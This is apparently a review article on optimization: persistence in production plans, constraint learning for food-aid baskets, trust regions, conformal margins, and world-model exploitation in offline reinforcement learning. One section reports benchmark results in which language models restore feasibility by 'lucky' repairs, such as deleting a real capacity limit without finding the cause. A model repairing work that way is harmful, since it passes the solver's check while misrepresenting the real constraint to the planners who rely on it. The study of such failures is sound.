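Suppose a plant makes 1,000 units a month, split between products A and B. A earns $1,010 a unit in odd months and $1,000 in even months, and B does the reverse. The most profitable plan makes only A one month and only B the next, for $12.12 million a year. Making 500 of each every month earns $12.06 million, about 0.5% less. If τ is 0.5%, the second step produces a steady plan. If τ is zero, the plan keeps alternating, because the second step is limited to plans that earn the maximum profit. The value of τ therefore matters as much as the ranking. DeJans's team varied τ, penalties and demand targets in overnight runs that showed planners how much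 profit they would give up for each gain in stability.

A modeler could instead combine the objectives in one formula and give profit a very large weight. Brown and Rosenthal advise against this because of rounding errors. They once saw a model with 14 objectives, each weighted at least ten times as heavily as the next, so the largest weight was at least ten trillion times the smallest. Ordinary computer arithmetic keeps only about 16 digits.

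### Choosing among nearly equal plans

Planners still objected to the first optimal plan for reasons the model didn't cover. It included a troublesome changeover between products and relied on an unreliable supplier to increase deliveries smoothly. DeJans's team therefore had the solver return several plans within a few percent of the best objective value. The third-best plan avoided the changeover at a cost of 0.3% of margin.

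That 0.3% may not have been a real loss. Everyone at the company agreed that the demand forecasts were wrong, and a forecast error could easily change the ranking of plans that close together. The changeover, by contrast, was a problem a manufacturing planner could recognize immediately.

A menu of plans is less useful against errors that readers can't see, because they all come from the same model. In the Wyndor model with 0.3 typed instead of 3, the best plan has a stated profit of $4,200. Every plan within 3% of that profit needs more than 22 hours in Plant 3, where only 18 are available.

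### Limits on changes from the last plan

Companies usually solve a planning model again whenever the data change, and a small change can produce a very different plan. Brown, Dell and Wood (1997), in *Optimization and Persistence*, call this one of the most common sources of complaints about optimization. Their remedy, persistence, is to make the previous plan an input to the model and limit or penalize departures from it.

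For quantities, the modeler can require each variable to stay within a set distance of its previous value, or charge a penalty for each unit of change. For yes-or-no decisions, the usual measure is the Hamming distance, which counts the decisions that change. If each xj is 0 or 1, the distance is:

```
H  =  the sum of xj        over decisions that were 0 before
    + the sum of (1 − xj)  over decisions that were 1 before
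```

H is a linear function of the new plan, so a limit such as H ≤ 3 can be added to the model as an ordinary constraint. Setting a minimum for H instead is one way to make the plans on a menu differ from each other.

The US Coast Guard used an optimization model to schedule 16 cutters, week by week, for three months at a time. In the summer of 1994, one cutter's three-week period out of service was postponed by three weeks. The model's new schedule added or removed 52 weeks of patrol and affected 11 cutters. Brown and colleagues then reversed the roles of objective and constraint. The revised model minimized a weighted count of changes while keeping total travel time within the original schedule's 570 hours. It made only 11 such changes, five of them for the delayed cutter, and solved about three times faster.

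Kellogg, the cereal company, had a similar problem with an 18-month planning model. When planners changed distant demand estimates for a few products, the model rearranged production across months and factories. The company switched to planning five months at a time. The solver plans months one to five, fixes the plan for month one, then plans months two to six, and so on. This ignores some useful information about later months, but forecasts of promotions 18 months away were poor anyway.

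Persistence can also limit the damage from an error in the model. Suppose Wyndor has been making two doors and six windows when someone mistypes the hours for a door, and each new plan may change the number of doors by at most one. The next plan has three doors and needs 21 hours in Plant 3, compared with 24 without the limit. That is still more than the plant has, but by three hours instead of six. If nobody corrects the figure, the following plan can reach four doors, because the limit is measured from the previous plan even if that plan was unworkable.

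### Constraints that bring back the old plan

Safeguards that let people correct a model also let them prevent it from changing anything. DeJans writes that people in large organizations rarely reject a model openly. Instead, they say it "does not capture our situation" and add constraints until its results match their views.

Adding a constraint can only remove plans, so the best achievable profit either stays the same or falls. If Wyndor's managers are used to making four doors and three windows, they can add a rule that requires at least four doors. The solver then returns their old plan as optimal, although it earns $900 less than the real optimum. The managers could mistake this result for independent support for the old plan, when it follows from the rule they added.

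Some of the manufacturer's constraints were obsolete. DeJans watched a planner spend 45 minutes honoring a supplier minimum from a contract that had expired two quarters earlier. An infeasible subset would include such a constraint only if it conflicted with others. Removing each protected constraint in turn and re-solving the model would show which ones are expensive, but someone who knows the operation still has to decide which are obsolete.

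### The reported gains

DeJans reports that over two years the new system let the company make more than 40,000 additional units a year and raised profit by almost $400 million. He calls the figures aggregate and approximate, and nobody outside the company can check them because it is anonymous. He compares results before and after the change but doesn't estimate what the company would have earned without it.

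DeJans may also have a commercial interest. His byline lists him at Gurobi, which sells a solver that finds infeasible subsets and relaxes constraints, although the note at the end of the article lists him at Amazon. His account is better evidence that planners will use these tools than of how much money the tools make.

### Repairs by language models

In DeJans's account, people decided how to resolve each conflict. Ao, Simchi-Levi and Wang (2026), in *Solver-in-the-Loop*, tested whether language models can make these decisions. They took working linear programs and automatically made each one infeasible in one of nine ways, such as reversing an inequality or inflating a demand. A language model could request an irreducible infeasible subset, or relax, delete or rewrite a constraint, after which the solver ran again. In one problem, capacity was 100 units and two products had minimums of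 60 and 50. A model trained for the task requested the subset, lowered the 50 to 40, and finished in two steps.

The test covered 26 models, with 450 problems for each. These are some of the results:

| Language model | Repaired within five steps | Conflicting constraints correctly identified |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, trained on similar problems | 95.3% | 62.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86.2% | 50.1% |
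| o4-mini | 86.2% | 47.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 81.8% | 40.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 56.7% | 34.5% |

The second column is much lower than the first because a model can restore feasibility without finding the cause. Ao and colleagues call such repairs "lucky". They can be harmful in practice, since deleting a real capacity limit also restores feasibility.

The small trained model may also have learned how the test creates errors. In a transport problem where demand exceeded supply, it made the correct repair by lowering the largest demand. The published procedure for creating that type of error always inflates the largest demand, a rule that a real planner's mistakes would not follow.

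A month later, *OptiRepair* (Ao, Simchi-Levi and Wang, 2026) made the task more realistic by using supply chain models of up to five stages and 24 periods. A repair had to restore feasibility and also pass checks based on inventory theory. One check requires the largest change in orders between periods to be less than five times the average order. On average, 22 general-purpose models restored feasibility in 27.6% of problems, and about a quarter of their feasible repairs failed a check. Three models did badly mainly because they didn't follow the required output format. Among the other 19, about 13% of feasible repairs failed a check. The best general-purpose models completed 42.2% of problems, compared with 81.7% for a pair of small models trained for the task.

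One type of error in this test put holding costs in the wrong order but left the model feasible. The solver gave no warning, but one of the checks identified the problem directly, and the leading models then fixed it at least 90% of the time. A written check can therefore make an error that the solver doesn't report easy to fix, provided that someone thought of the check and set it strictly enough. The test for order swings, for example, would pass the plan of the plant that alternates between 1,000 units of a product and none, because its largest change of 1,000 is only twice its average of 500.

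The general-purpose models in both studies date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may well do better. The difference between errors a solver reports and errors it doesn't will probably last longer, because it comes from the feedback, not the language model.

### Formulations that run but are wrong

In *SemOPT*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had a language model write solver code for problems from industry and then review its own work three times. The reviews fixed 66.7% of the errors that made the code crash or the optimization model infeasible, but only 21.4% of the errors in code that ran but misrepresented the problem. The second kind was also more common.

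The gap can be far larger on problems that combine several requirements. The survey *Large Language Models as Optimizers* (2026) cites a test in which 91.1% of the models DeepSeek-V3.2 wrote were feasible and 0.5% were correct. ReLoop, the method behind that test, is similar to Li and Hai's. It changes a number in a constraint, and if the optimal value doesn't change, the constraint may be missing. This raised Claude Opus's share of correct formulations from 22.6% to 31.1%.

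Such tests still miss a lot. Zhang and colleagues ran ReLoop on outputs after proving that the mathematics and the code in each one disagreed. Where the code allowed plans that the mathematics ruled out, ReLoop passed 1,090 of the 1,109 outputs it judged. Some of those passes may have been correct, because the error may have been in the mathematics rather than the code.

Zhou and colleagues trained a language model to judge whether code matches a problem's description, then used it to guide a search for better formulations. On one set of complex problems, accuracy rose from 44.4% with a simple prompt to 66.7%. However, they labeled most of the judge's training examples correct or incorrect by whether the code produced the right optimal value. Li and colleagues found that formulations with the right value can still be wrong, so some of the examples labeled correct probably contained errors.

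Li and colleagues instead divide the checking among several language-model agents, which separately examine the objective, variables, constraints and code. This system reported no error in 85.3% of correct formulations, compared with 48.3% for a single checker. When a formulation contained an artificial error, the system's first diagnosis identified the exact type of error 40.3% of the time.

*TACIT* (2026) starts from complaints about the plans, which is also how DeJans's team learned about the swings. A language model proposes a missing constraint or objective term with its numbers left blank, and an optimization step fills them in from people's feedback on earlier solutions. In the experiments, a small amount of feedback could be enough to repair complex errors. Users had to recognize a bad plan but did not have to find the fault in the formulation themselves.

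## Food aid baskets: optimizing over a learned function

Some requirements are too vague to write as a formula, but people can supply examples of plans that meet them and plans that don't. Constraint learning means fitting a constraint or an objective to such examples. *Mixed-Integer Optimization with Constraint Learning* (Maragno, Wiberg and colleagues, 2021) applies it to food baskets for the World Food Programme, the United Nations agency for food aid. The baskets have to be cheap and nutritious, and people have to be willing to eat them.

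An earlier model for the agency kept baskets palatable with "unwritten rules" that its designers had worked out with nutrition experts. Maragno and colleagues replaced these rules with a learned score, and used Syria as their example. If x lists the daily grams of each of 25 foods, their formulation is roughly:

```
minimize     purchase cost + transport cost
subject to   shipments supply the basket at every delivery point
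             nutrients in x ≥ requirements
             salt = 5 g,  sugar = 20 g
             y = h(x)
             y ≥ 0.5
```

The learned function h predicts palatability on a scale from 0 (inedible) to 1 (perfect). Without its last two lines, the formulation is an ordinary linear program.

Maragno and colleagues generated the baskets by solving many diet problems with different food costs, and scored them with a formula based on experts' suggestions, not with ratings from people in Syria. The formula adds up the foods in each of five groups, such as oils or cereals, and lowers the score as each total moves away from the middle of a recommended range. For oils and fats, the range is 15 to 40 grams, so the ideal is 27.5 grams. Because the formula is known, the true score of any basket the solver picks can be calculated, which is rare in constraint learning. But a smooth formula with five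 totals is probably easier to learn than people's real opinions about food.

### Turning a tree or a neural network into constraints

A decision tree predicts a basket's score by applying a series of tests to its contents. Suppose a small tree predicts 0.3 for baskets with at most 40 grams of pulses. For baskets with more pulses, it predicts 0.45 if they have at most 20 grams of oil and 0.7 if they have more. Each of these three endpoints is a leaf, and its prediction is the average score of the training baskets that reach it.

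Let P and O be the grams of pulses and oil, and give each leaf a variable that is 1 if the basket belongs there and 0 otherwise. With a large number M and a tiny number e, the tree becomes:

```
P ≤ 40 + M·(1 − l1)
P ≥ 40 + e − M·(1 − l2),     O ≤ 20 + M·(1 − l2)
P ≥ 40 + e − M·(1 − l3),     O ≥ 20 + e − M·(1 − l3)
l1 + l2 + l3 = 1
y = 0.3·l1 + 0.45·l2 + 0.7·l3
```

When l3 is 1, the third line requires more than 40 grams of pulses and more than 20 of oil. When l3 is 0, M makes that line so loose that it has no effect. Requiring y ≥ 0.5 then forces the basket into the third leaf.

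The neural networks in this study consist of units that each calculate v = max(0, u), where u is a weighted sum of the unit's inputs plus a constant. If u always lies between a negative number L and a positive number U, one yes-or-no variable z is enough for each unit:

```
v ≥ u,     v ≥ 0
v ≤ u − L·(1 − z)
v ≤ U·z
```

If z is 1, the first and third conditions force v to equal u, and if z is 0, v must be 0. The food basket network has 100 such units. A model like this, with linear constraints and some variables limited to whole numbers, is called a mixed-integer linear program. The translation is exact, so the solver optimizes over the learned function, including all its errors.

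### Accurate in validation, wrong at the optimum

Maragno and colleagues validated each learned function by testing it on baskets held back from training. They then solved the problem with 100 different sets of costs and compared the predicted palatability of the chosen baskets with the true values. The table gives the mean squared error, which is the average squared difference between predicted and true values. The results in the last column also use a trust region, a limit that keeps the chosen basket near the data used to fit the function.

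| Learned function | Validation | Chosen baskets | Chosen baskets, with trust region |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear regression | 0.046 | 0.256 | 0.042 |
| Decision tree | 0.014 | 0.273 | 0.059 |
| Random forest (average of many trees) | 0.018 | 0.252 | 0.025 |
| Gradient-boosted trees (weighted sum of trees) | 0.006 | 0.250 | 0.017 |
| Neural network | 0.001 | 0.055 | 0.001 |

Taking square roots puts these errors on the palatability scale. The decision tree's typical error was 0.12 in validation and 0.52 on the chosen baskets, so a basket it predicted to be just above the 0.5 minimum could be almost inedible. The neural network's typical error rose from 0.03 to 0.23.

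Validation error was also a poor guide to which function would be safest. The boosted trees had about an eighth of linear regression's validation error, but their errors on the chosen baskets were almost equal.

A validation score is an average over baskets that resemble the training data, but the solver's chosen basket may not resemble them. Suppose no training basket in the third leaf of the small tree has more than 40 grams of oil. The tree doesn't split on oil again, so it also gives 0.7 to a basket with 200 grams. If oil is the cheapest source of energy, the solver may choose that basket. No validation basket contains so much oil, so the validation score can't reflect the error in that prediction.

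Errors inside the range of the data matter too. The cheapest basket in the third leaf often lies at the leaf's edge, with barely more than 40 grams of pulses and 20 of oil. The prediction of 0.7 is an average over the whole leaf, and baskets with slightly less oil get 0.45. True palatability changes gradually, so it is probably below 0.7 at the edge. This may be why, with a trust region, the decision tree's error was still four times its validation error, while the error of the neural network, which has no such jumps, returned to 0.001.

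### Weighted averages of known baskets

The trust region in the table is the convex hull of the training baskets, the smallest convex set that contains them all. It consists of every weighted average of the baskets. If the data are baskets b1, ..., bN, a plan x is in the hull when some weights w satisfy:

```
x = w1·b1 + ... + wN·bN
w1 + ... + wN = 1
w1, ..., wN ≥ 0
```

These constraints are linear, but they add one variable for each basket, and the full dataset has 121,589 baskets. Maragno and colleagues therefore describe a method for convex problems that starts with a few baskets and adds others only while they can improve the plan.

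A hull can enforce rules that nobody wrote down. A hull of meals that people had eaten would have excluded Dantzig's 200 bouillon cubes. Maragno and colleagues also used a hull to design chemotherapy for stomach cancer from clinical trial records, which list whether each drug was used and at what dose. Every record without a drug lists its dose as zero. A plan without that drug can only average such records, so the drug's dose in the plan is also zero.

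Upper and lower bounds on each variable are a weaker safeguard because they ignore correlations between variables. In *A Method for Controlling Extrapolation when Visualizing and Optimizing the Prediction Profiles*, Ash, Lancaster and Gotwalt (2022) fitted a linear model of diabetes progression and maximized its prediction while keeping every variable inside its observed range. The result combined high LDL cholesterol with low total cholesterol, which is impossible because the total includes LDL. Its leverage, a measure of distance from the center of the data that accounts for correlations, was 8.62, compared with a maximum of 0.18 in the training data.

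### Gaps and empty space

A convex hull includes the gaps in the data. If some baskets are based on wheat and others on rice, the hull also contains half-and-half baskets that nobody has rated. The clustered version sorts the data into groups, gives each group its own hull, and requires the plan to lie in one of these hulls. With 50 clusters solved in parallel, the food problem took 89% less time to solve, and the cost rose by less than 0.25% on average.

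With many variables, the hull can have the opposite problem and be too small. Suppose a ball centered at the origin contains all the data. Any plan x in the hull is a weighted average of data points, so x·x is the same weighted average of the values b·x over the data points b. At least one b must then satisfy b·x ≥ x·x, which means that x lies in the ball whose diameter runs from the origin to b. This ball has at most half the radius of the large one, so in n dimensions it has at most 1/2ⁿ of the volume. The hull of N points therefore fills at most N/2ⁿ of the large ball. With salt and sugar fixed, 23 foods can vary, so the hull of 121,589 baskets fills at most 1.4% of the ball.

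Good baskets can easily lie outside such a small region. Maragno and colleagues cite research showing that in high dimensions, models that predict well on new data are usually extrapolating. They therefore enlarge the hull to allow plans up to a distance ε outside the original. In a simplified test with a decision tree, true palatability stayed around the required 0.5 until ε reached about 0.25. A modeler who doesn't know the true scores can't run this test and has to guess how large ε should be.

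Sparse data make even the shape of the region uncertain. In simulations by Ash and colleagues, a method based on correlations missed many extrapolated points when variables far outnumbered observations. They had deliberately made it lenient because correlations in a few records can arise by chance.

### Letting some models object

Maragno and colleagues' second safeguard is an ensemble, several models fitted to the same task. They trained each one on a different random sample of the data and allowed at most a fraction α of them to predict a palatability below 0.5. For P models with predictions y1, ..., yP, the rule is:

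```
yi ≥ 0.5 − M·(1 − zi)          for each model i
z1 + ... + zP ≥ (1 − α)·P
each zi is 0 or 1
```

With 25 models and an α of 10%, up to two can object. If α is zero, every model has to accept the basket.

In a test with 25 decision trees, lowering α from 50% to zero raised the cost by 2.5% and true palatability by 11.3%. That seems a good trade, although the trees had predicted that palatability would rise by 20.8%. In another test, replacing a single model with ten models and an α of 25% raised true palatability by 9.4% for neural networks but only 2.1% for decision trees, and raised the cost by 0.5% in both cases.

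Disagreement among the models is useful only where their errors differ. If no training basket has more than 40 grams of oil, all 25 trees may give the same high score to a basket with 200 grams, so an ensemble doesn't replace a trust region.

It can also be slow. With 25 sets of boosted trees, the average problem took 133 minutes, and one took almost 27 hours. The 2026 tutorial *Constraint Learning by Optimizing over Trained Neural Networks* covers how to calibrate a neural network so that constraint learning works better and more efficiently.

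### Which trust region works best?

Shi, Emadikhiav and colleagues (2022), in *Constraint Learning to Define Trust Regions in Predictive-Model Embedded Optimization*, compared several trust regions. (An earlier version had the title *Careful! Training Relevance is Real*.) They fitted learned functions to data from seven mathematical test functions with known minimums, for a total of 210 problems. This is how much each region reduced the gap between the predicted and true values of the chosen plan:

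| Trust region | Reduction in error |
|---|---|
| Isolation forest | 81.6% |
| One-class support vector machine (a learned boundary around the data) | 75.2% |
| Distance to the nearest data point | 62.5% |
| Distance from the center, adjusted for correlations | 52.4% |
| Convex hull | 49.9% |
| Distance from the main directions of variation | 23.3% |

An isolation forest splits the data at random until it has separated the points. Unusual points end up alone after a few splits, so Shi and colleagues require the plan to be in a deep leaf of every tree. Some researchers penalize distance from the data instead of limiting it, much as developers of language models penalize distance from a reference model.

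Shi and colleagues drew the test data from normal distributions centered on the true minimum, which favored trust regions that stay close to the center of the data. On one function, linear regression explained about 3% of the variation, so its predictions were almost worthless. The plans chosen with it had an average true value of 3,408 without a trust region and 8 with an isolation forest, compared with a true minimum of zero. The trust region must have been almost entirely responsible for getting that close to the minimum. In a second test, they removed the data nearest the minimum. The isolation forest again did best, but the remaining data still surrounded the minimum.

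Zhu and Burer (2024), in *An Extended Validity Domain for Constraint Learning*, used the same seven functions but also tested data spread evenly over the allowed range. With those data, the convex hull had a lower median error than the isolation forest on four of the seven, so the ranking of trust regions depends on how the data are distributed.

Their own method uses an extended hull, formed from plans together with their observed outcomes. In one example, they minimize (x − 1.75)² after observing it at 1, 1.75, 2.25 and 3. The best-fitting straight line through these observations is 0.5x − 0.406. The ordinary hull allows any x from 1 to 3, so the solver picks 1, where the line predicts 0.09 but the true value is 0.56. The extended hull excludes x = 1 with a value of 0.09, because the only observation at x = 1 has a value of 0.56. The solver instead picks 1.375, where the prediction is 0.28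 and the true value is 0.14.

In 37,800 experiments, predictions of the chosen plan's value were more accurate under the extended hull than under the ordinary hull in just over 55% of cases, and the most common result was a tie. The extended hull can also exclude good plans. In the example, a perfect model would predict (x − 1.75)² exactly, but the extended hull touches that curve only at the four observed points, so the solver could choose only those points. In a pricing test, the extended hull cut the median prediction error to 16% of its level under simple bounds, but made the error in the optimal value almost 11 times as large.

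Zhu and Burer also set avocado prices in eight US regions using a demand function learned from sales data. These are the predicted weekly profits:

| Limit on prices | Predicted profit |
|---|---|
| At most $2.00 | $45.84 million |
| Observed range in each region | $39.51 million |
| Convex hull | $38.02 million |
| Extended hull | $32.54 million |

Under the first limit, seven of the eight prices rose to $2.00, far from most of the data. Zhu and Burer consider the last figure the most reliable, partly because it is close to the historical average revenue of $31.10 million for an off-season week. That is plausible, but nobody knows how much revenue the other prices would have produced, and a lower forecast isn't necessarily more accurate.

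### A margin based on held-out data

The ensemble rule has no proof that its plans really meet the requirement. Ovalle, Biegler and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Mixed-Integer Constraint Learning with Feasibility Guarantees*, tried to provide one with conformal prediction, which uses held-out records to set a safety margin. For a numerical outcome, they train a second function, u(x), to estimate the size of the first one's error. With 200 held-out records, they divide each actual error by its estimate, sort the results, and call the 181st smallest q. A plan that has to reach a minimum t must then satisfy:

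```
h(x) − q·u(x)  ≥  t
```

If a new record comes from the same source, its result is equally likely to take any of the 201 places in the ranking. The probability that this result is no larger than q is therefore at least 181/201, or about 90%, so the interval h(x) ± q·u(x) contains the outcome with at least that probability.

A plan chosen by a solver doesn't come from the same source. Ovalle and colleagues handle this in their proof by assuming that, among truly good plans and among truly bad ones, passing the constraint has no effect on how often the interval contains the true value. But when a bad plan passes, its whole interval is above t while its true value is below t. The interval therefore misses the true value for every bad plan that passes, although the proof assumes it misses at most 10% of the time. The assumption can hold exactly only if no bad plan ever passes, which is a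 stronger claim than the one being proved. Ovalle and colleagues call an assumption of this kind unavoidable and report that theirs held approximately in their experiments.

The experiments are therefore better evidence than the theorem. They included 100 chemical reactor design problems, in which known equations determine the reactor's true behavior. The conformal method reached the target of 90% workable plans with all four types of learned function, while the ensembles came close only with neural networks. The added safety worsened the objective value by about 7%.

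Ovalle and colleagues tested the conformal method and ensembles of five and ten networks on food baskets from Maragno and colleagues' data. Only the conformal method met the 90% target, and costs differed by about 1%. The researchers treated the predictions of another neural network, trained on 5,000 baskets, as the true scores. That network could also be wrong about baskets unlike its training data, so this test is weaker than the one on the reactor.

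Unlike a larger margin, more data can cover the kind of basket the solver actually chooses. *Optimization with Dynamic Constraint Learning (DCL)* (2026) defines its trust region by the current dataset, so the region changes when the data change. If no plan in the region satisfies the learned constraint, the problem has no solution at that stage. For food aid, the agency could ask people to try a proposed basket, add their ratings to the data, and solve again.

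## Agents that plan inside a learned model

The food basket solver needed only one prediction for each basket. An agent that acts over time needs a chain of predictions, because the result of one action determines what the next can achieve. In model-based reinforcement learning, an agent learns from records to predict the results of its actions, then searches for the actions with the best predicted outcome. Many researchers call the learned predictor a world model. It plays the same role as a solver's formulation, but no person wrote it or can read it through.

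The usual framework is the Markov decision process. At each step, an agent in state s takes an action a, earns a reward r(s, a), and moves to a new state with probabilities that depend only on s and a. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and its return is the expected total reward, with a reward t steps ahead multiplied by γᵗ. The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1, so the agent looks roughly 1/(1 − γ) steps ahead.

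### Small errors over many steps

Suppose a robot must cross a cluttered room without falling. At every step it has ten moves, each of which actually keeps it upright 97% of the time. The world model estimates this chance as either 96% or 98% for each move, with equal probability, so its errors are small and average zero. A planner that maximizes the predicted chance of success finds a move rated 98% almost every time, because all ten moves are rated 96% in only about one of every 1,024 steps.

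| Steps | Real chance of staying upright | Average prediction for random moves | Average prediction for the planner's moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97% | 97% | 98% |
| 5 | 86% | 86% | 90% |
| 20 | 54% | 54% | 67% |
| 50 | 22% | 22% | 36% |

The optimizer's curse applies at every step, and the overestimates multiply. If the room takes 20 steps to cross and a corridor around it works 60% of the time, the planner chooses the room, although the corridor is better. In practice, a world model makes much larger errors in states that its data don't cover. A wrong prediction can also put the imagined robot in such a state, where the next prediction starts.

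*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) defines exploitation as a reversal, in which one policy is better than another in the model but worse in reality. The paper proves that reversals are unavoidable when the agent can vary the probabilities of its actions continuously, unless the model ranks every policy correctly or all policies are equally good in the model or in reality. If a small change to a policy raises the return in the model and lowers it in reality, the old and new policies form a reversed pair. If no such change exists for any policy, the two returns always rise and fall together, so the model's ranking is correct.

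Many reversals are too small to matter, so the paper also works out how large they can be. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the model's probability for any set of next states is wrong by at most 0.1 percentage points. With γ = 0.9, the largest possible reversal is about 0.09, out of a maximum return of 10. With γ = 0.99, the agent looks ten times as far ahead, and the largest possible reversal is about a hundred times as large, at 9 out of a maximum return of 100.

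### A charge for uncertainty

The danger that an agent will exploit errors in its model is greatest in offline reinforcement learning, where it has a fixed set of records and can't test a plan before using it. To reduce this danger, *MOPO* (Yu, Thomas et al., 2020) subtracts a penalty from the reward wherever the model is uncertain, and *MOReL* (Kidambi, Netrapalli et al., 2020) ends any simulated plan that leaves the states covered by the records.

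Yu and colleagues justified their penalty with a lower bound on the real return. For a policy π, let R(π) be its real return and M(π) its return in the model. Let V(s) be its real return from state s onward, and let G(s, a) be the average of V over the model's next states minus its average over the real next states.

Now imagine a run in which the model supplies the first j transitions and reality supplies the rest, and let W(j) be its expected return. W(0) is R(π), and W(j) approaches M(π) as j grows. W(j) and W(j+1) differ in a single transition, after which both follow reality, so:

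```
W(j+1) − W(j)  =  γ^(j+1) · average of G(sj, aj)

M(π) − R(π)    =  sum over j of  γ^(j+1) · average of G(sj, aj)
```

The second line adds up the first for all j, and the states and actions in both come from runs in the model.

V is unknown, but with rewards between 0 and 1 it must lie between 0 and 1/(1 − γ). Suppose u(s, a) is at least as large as the model's error in the probability of any set of next states. Moving a share u of the probability changes the average of V by at most u/(1 − γ), so G can't exceed that. This gives the bound:

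```
R(π)  ≥  sum over j of  γ^j · average of [ r(sj, aj) − λ·u(sj, aj) ]

where λ = γ/(1 − γ)
```

The right side is the return in the model after subtracting the penalty. Call it P(π), and let U(π) be the discounted total of u along the model's runs. If the planner picks the policy π* with the highest P, then for any other policy π:

```
R(π*)  ≥  P(π*)  ≥  P(π)  =  M(π) − λ·U(π)  ≥  R(π) − 2λ·U(π)
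```

The last step holds because the model's estimate of a return can be off by at most λ·U(π) in either direction. The planner therefore does nearly as well as any policy that stays where u is small. That should include the policy that produced the records, since the model was trained on the states it visited.

### What the estimate of uncertainty must do

The proof requires the error estimate u to be at least as large as the true error for every state and action, including those with no data. Yu and colleagues assume such an estimate in the theory but don't have one in practice, so they train an ensemble of neural networks that each predict a mean and a spread for the next state, and use the largest spread as u. They acknowledge that this estimate comes with no guarantee.

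The spread can overstate or understate the model's error. A model may give the correct odds for a fair coin and still predict a wide spread of results, so the planner is penalized where there is no error. In unfamiliar states, all the networks may predict a narrow spread around the wrong result, and the penalty is then too small.

The bound is also very loose, as reviewers pointed out in the NeurIPS meta-review of *MOPO* (2020). With γ = 0.99, λ is 99, so an error of one percentage point subtracts 0.99 from a per-step reward of at most 1. A planner that used this value would avoid almost everything. Yu and colleagues instead tune λ, which makes the method more useful but gives up the guarantee.

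### Twelve tests with simulated robots

Both groups tested their methods on D4RL, a benchmark of recorded runs by simulated robots. It has four kinds of records for each of three robots (a half-cheetah, a one-legged hopper and a two-legged walker). "Random" records come from an untrained policy and "medium" ones from a partly trained policy. "Mixed" records include everything a policy did while it learned, and "medium-expert" ones combine runs from a fully trained policy with runs from a weaker one. A score of 0 matches random behavior and 100 matches an expert.

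| Records and robot | Imitation of the records | Model-based, no penalty | MOPO | MOReL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random, hopper | 1.6 | 4.5 | 11.7 | 53.6 |
| Mixed, hopper | 11.8 | 49.8 | 67.5 | 93.6 |
| Medium-expert, half-cheetah | 35.8 | 9.7 | 63.3 | 53.3 |
| Medium-expert, hopper | 111.9 | 56.0 | 23.7 | 108.7 |
| Medium-expert, walker | 6.4 | 7.6 | 44.6 | 95.6 |
| Average of all 12 | 25.1 | 23.5 | 36.7 | 64.4 |

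Without a penalty, agents that used the learned model did slightly worse on average than agents that copied the recorded behavior. MOPO, which adds a penalty, did better than the version without one in 11 of the 12 settings.

Yu and colleagues also tested whether the penalty still allowed useful departures from the data. In one task, they used records of a half-cheetah learning to run but rewarded jumping instead. The best recorded run scored 1,809 under the new reward, training without the penalty scored 2,971, and MOPO scored 4,017. In a second task, an ant-like robot that had learned to run straight had to run at an angle. MOPO scored 2,531, compared with 2,312 for the best recorded run and 14 without the penalty. Restricting the robots to recorded behavior could not have produced these gains.

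MOReL trains four networks and treats a state and action as unknown if any two networks' predictions differ by more than a threshold. An imagined plan that reaches an unknown pair moves to a state called HALT, where it stays and earns a large negative reward. MOPO's softer penalty lets a plan cross a few doubtful states and return. MOReL's average score was much higher than MOPO's, but the two systems also used different learning algorithms and settings, so stopping the plan may not be the reason.

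Kidambi and colleagues also ran their planner without the HALT state. It did fairly well at first, but after a few hundred rounds of improvement inside the model, its real performance fell sharply on three of the four robots. With HALT, real performance rose steadily, and the predicted return never went far above the real return.

### Exploitation in 2026

Planners still exploit errors in world models, although the models have improved a great deal since 2020. *SAFER* (2026), a paper on automated driving, notes that the newest Dreamer agents, from 2025, train entirely inside a world model of complex environments. Many recent planners use latent world models, which predict a compressed representation of a camera image instead of a short list of positions and speeds.

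*Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models* (2026) trained a planner for a robot arm that moves a cube, while keeping the world model fixed. In some of the failures, the gripper missed the cube, but the model predicted that the cube would attach itself to the arm. A better search can't repair this, since the plan really is excellent according to the model. The researchers therefore ran the planner, added its failures to the training data, retrained the world model, and then retrained the planner. These are the success rates:

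| World model | Goals | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeWM | Easy | 92.7% | 95.0% |
| LeWM | Hard | 83.4% | 88.6% |
| PLDM | Easy | 85.3% | 93.3% |
| PLDM | Hard | 66.6% | 84.8% |

PLDM's failure rate on the hard goals fell by more than half. The data now cover the plans that the search prefers, as with new ratings for food baskets. But more rounds don't always help. The researchers ran two rounds and kept whichever did better on validation tests, the first for LeWM and the second for PLDM. They don't say when exploitation returns.

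*A Plan or an Adversarial Example?* (2026) analyzes failed plans as adversarial examples, inputs that a search has tuned until a neural network misjudges them. It cites an earlier case in which the predicted return stayed high during planning while the real return fell. It also describes several remedies, including penalizing plans that look unlike the recorded ones and retraining the world model on deliberately misleading sequences. Another remedy, ACID, adds a model's residual error to the objective that the planner minimizes, with reported gains on four world models. The paper's own contributions include a test of whether a planner needs repair.

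Such a test is useful because some failures don't involve exploitation, as the search may have missed a good plan. *Measuring the Planner in Latent World Model Evaluation* (2026) defines model error as the lowest failure rate that any planner could reach with the same world model, cost function and computing budget. Any additional failures by the actual planner are search error. Suppose a published planner fails 40% of the time and another planner using the same model fails 25% of the time. Model error is then at most 25 percentage points, and search error is at least 15. By this definition, exploitation that a different planner would avoid counts as search error, so a low model error doesn't mean the model is safe to search.

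### Planning for the worst case

Operations researchers had approached the same problem through robust optimization. In a robust Markov decision process, each state and action has an uncertainty set P(s, a) of possible next-state probabilities, and the agent looks for the policy with the best worst-case return. The main early papers are Iyengar's *Robust dynamic programming* (2002; journal version 2005) and Nilim and El Ghaoui's *Robust Control of Markov Decision Processes with Uncertain Transition Matrices* (2005).

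An ordinary Markov decision process can be solved with the Bellman equation, which defines the value of a state by the values of the states that may follow it. The robust version adds a minimum:

```
ordinary   V(s) = max over a of  [ r(s, a) + γ · average of V(next state) ]

robust     V(s) = max over a of  min over p in P(s, a) of
                                 [ r(s, a) + γ · average of V(next state) under p ]
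```

A program starts with a guess for V and applies the equation repeatedly until the values settle. Nilim and El Ghaoui show that taking the minimum adds almost no computation when the sets are built from standard statistical confidence regions. In their path-planning example, the robust strategy had a much better worst-case travel time even when they only guessed the amount of uncertainty.

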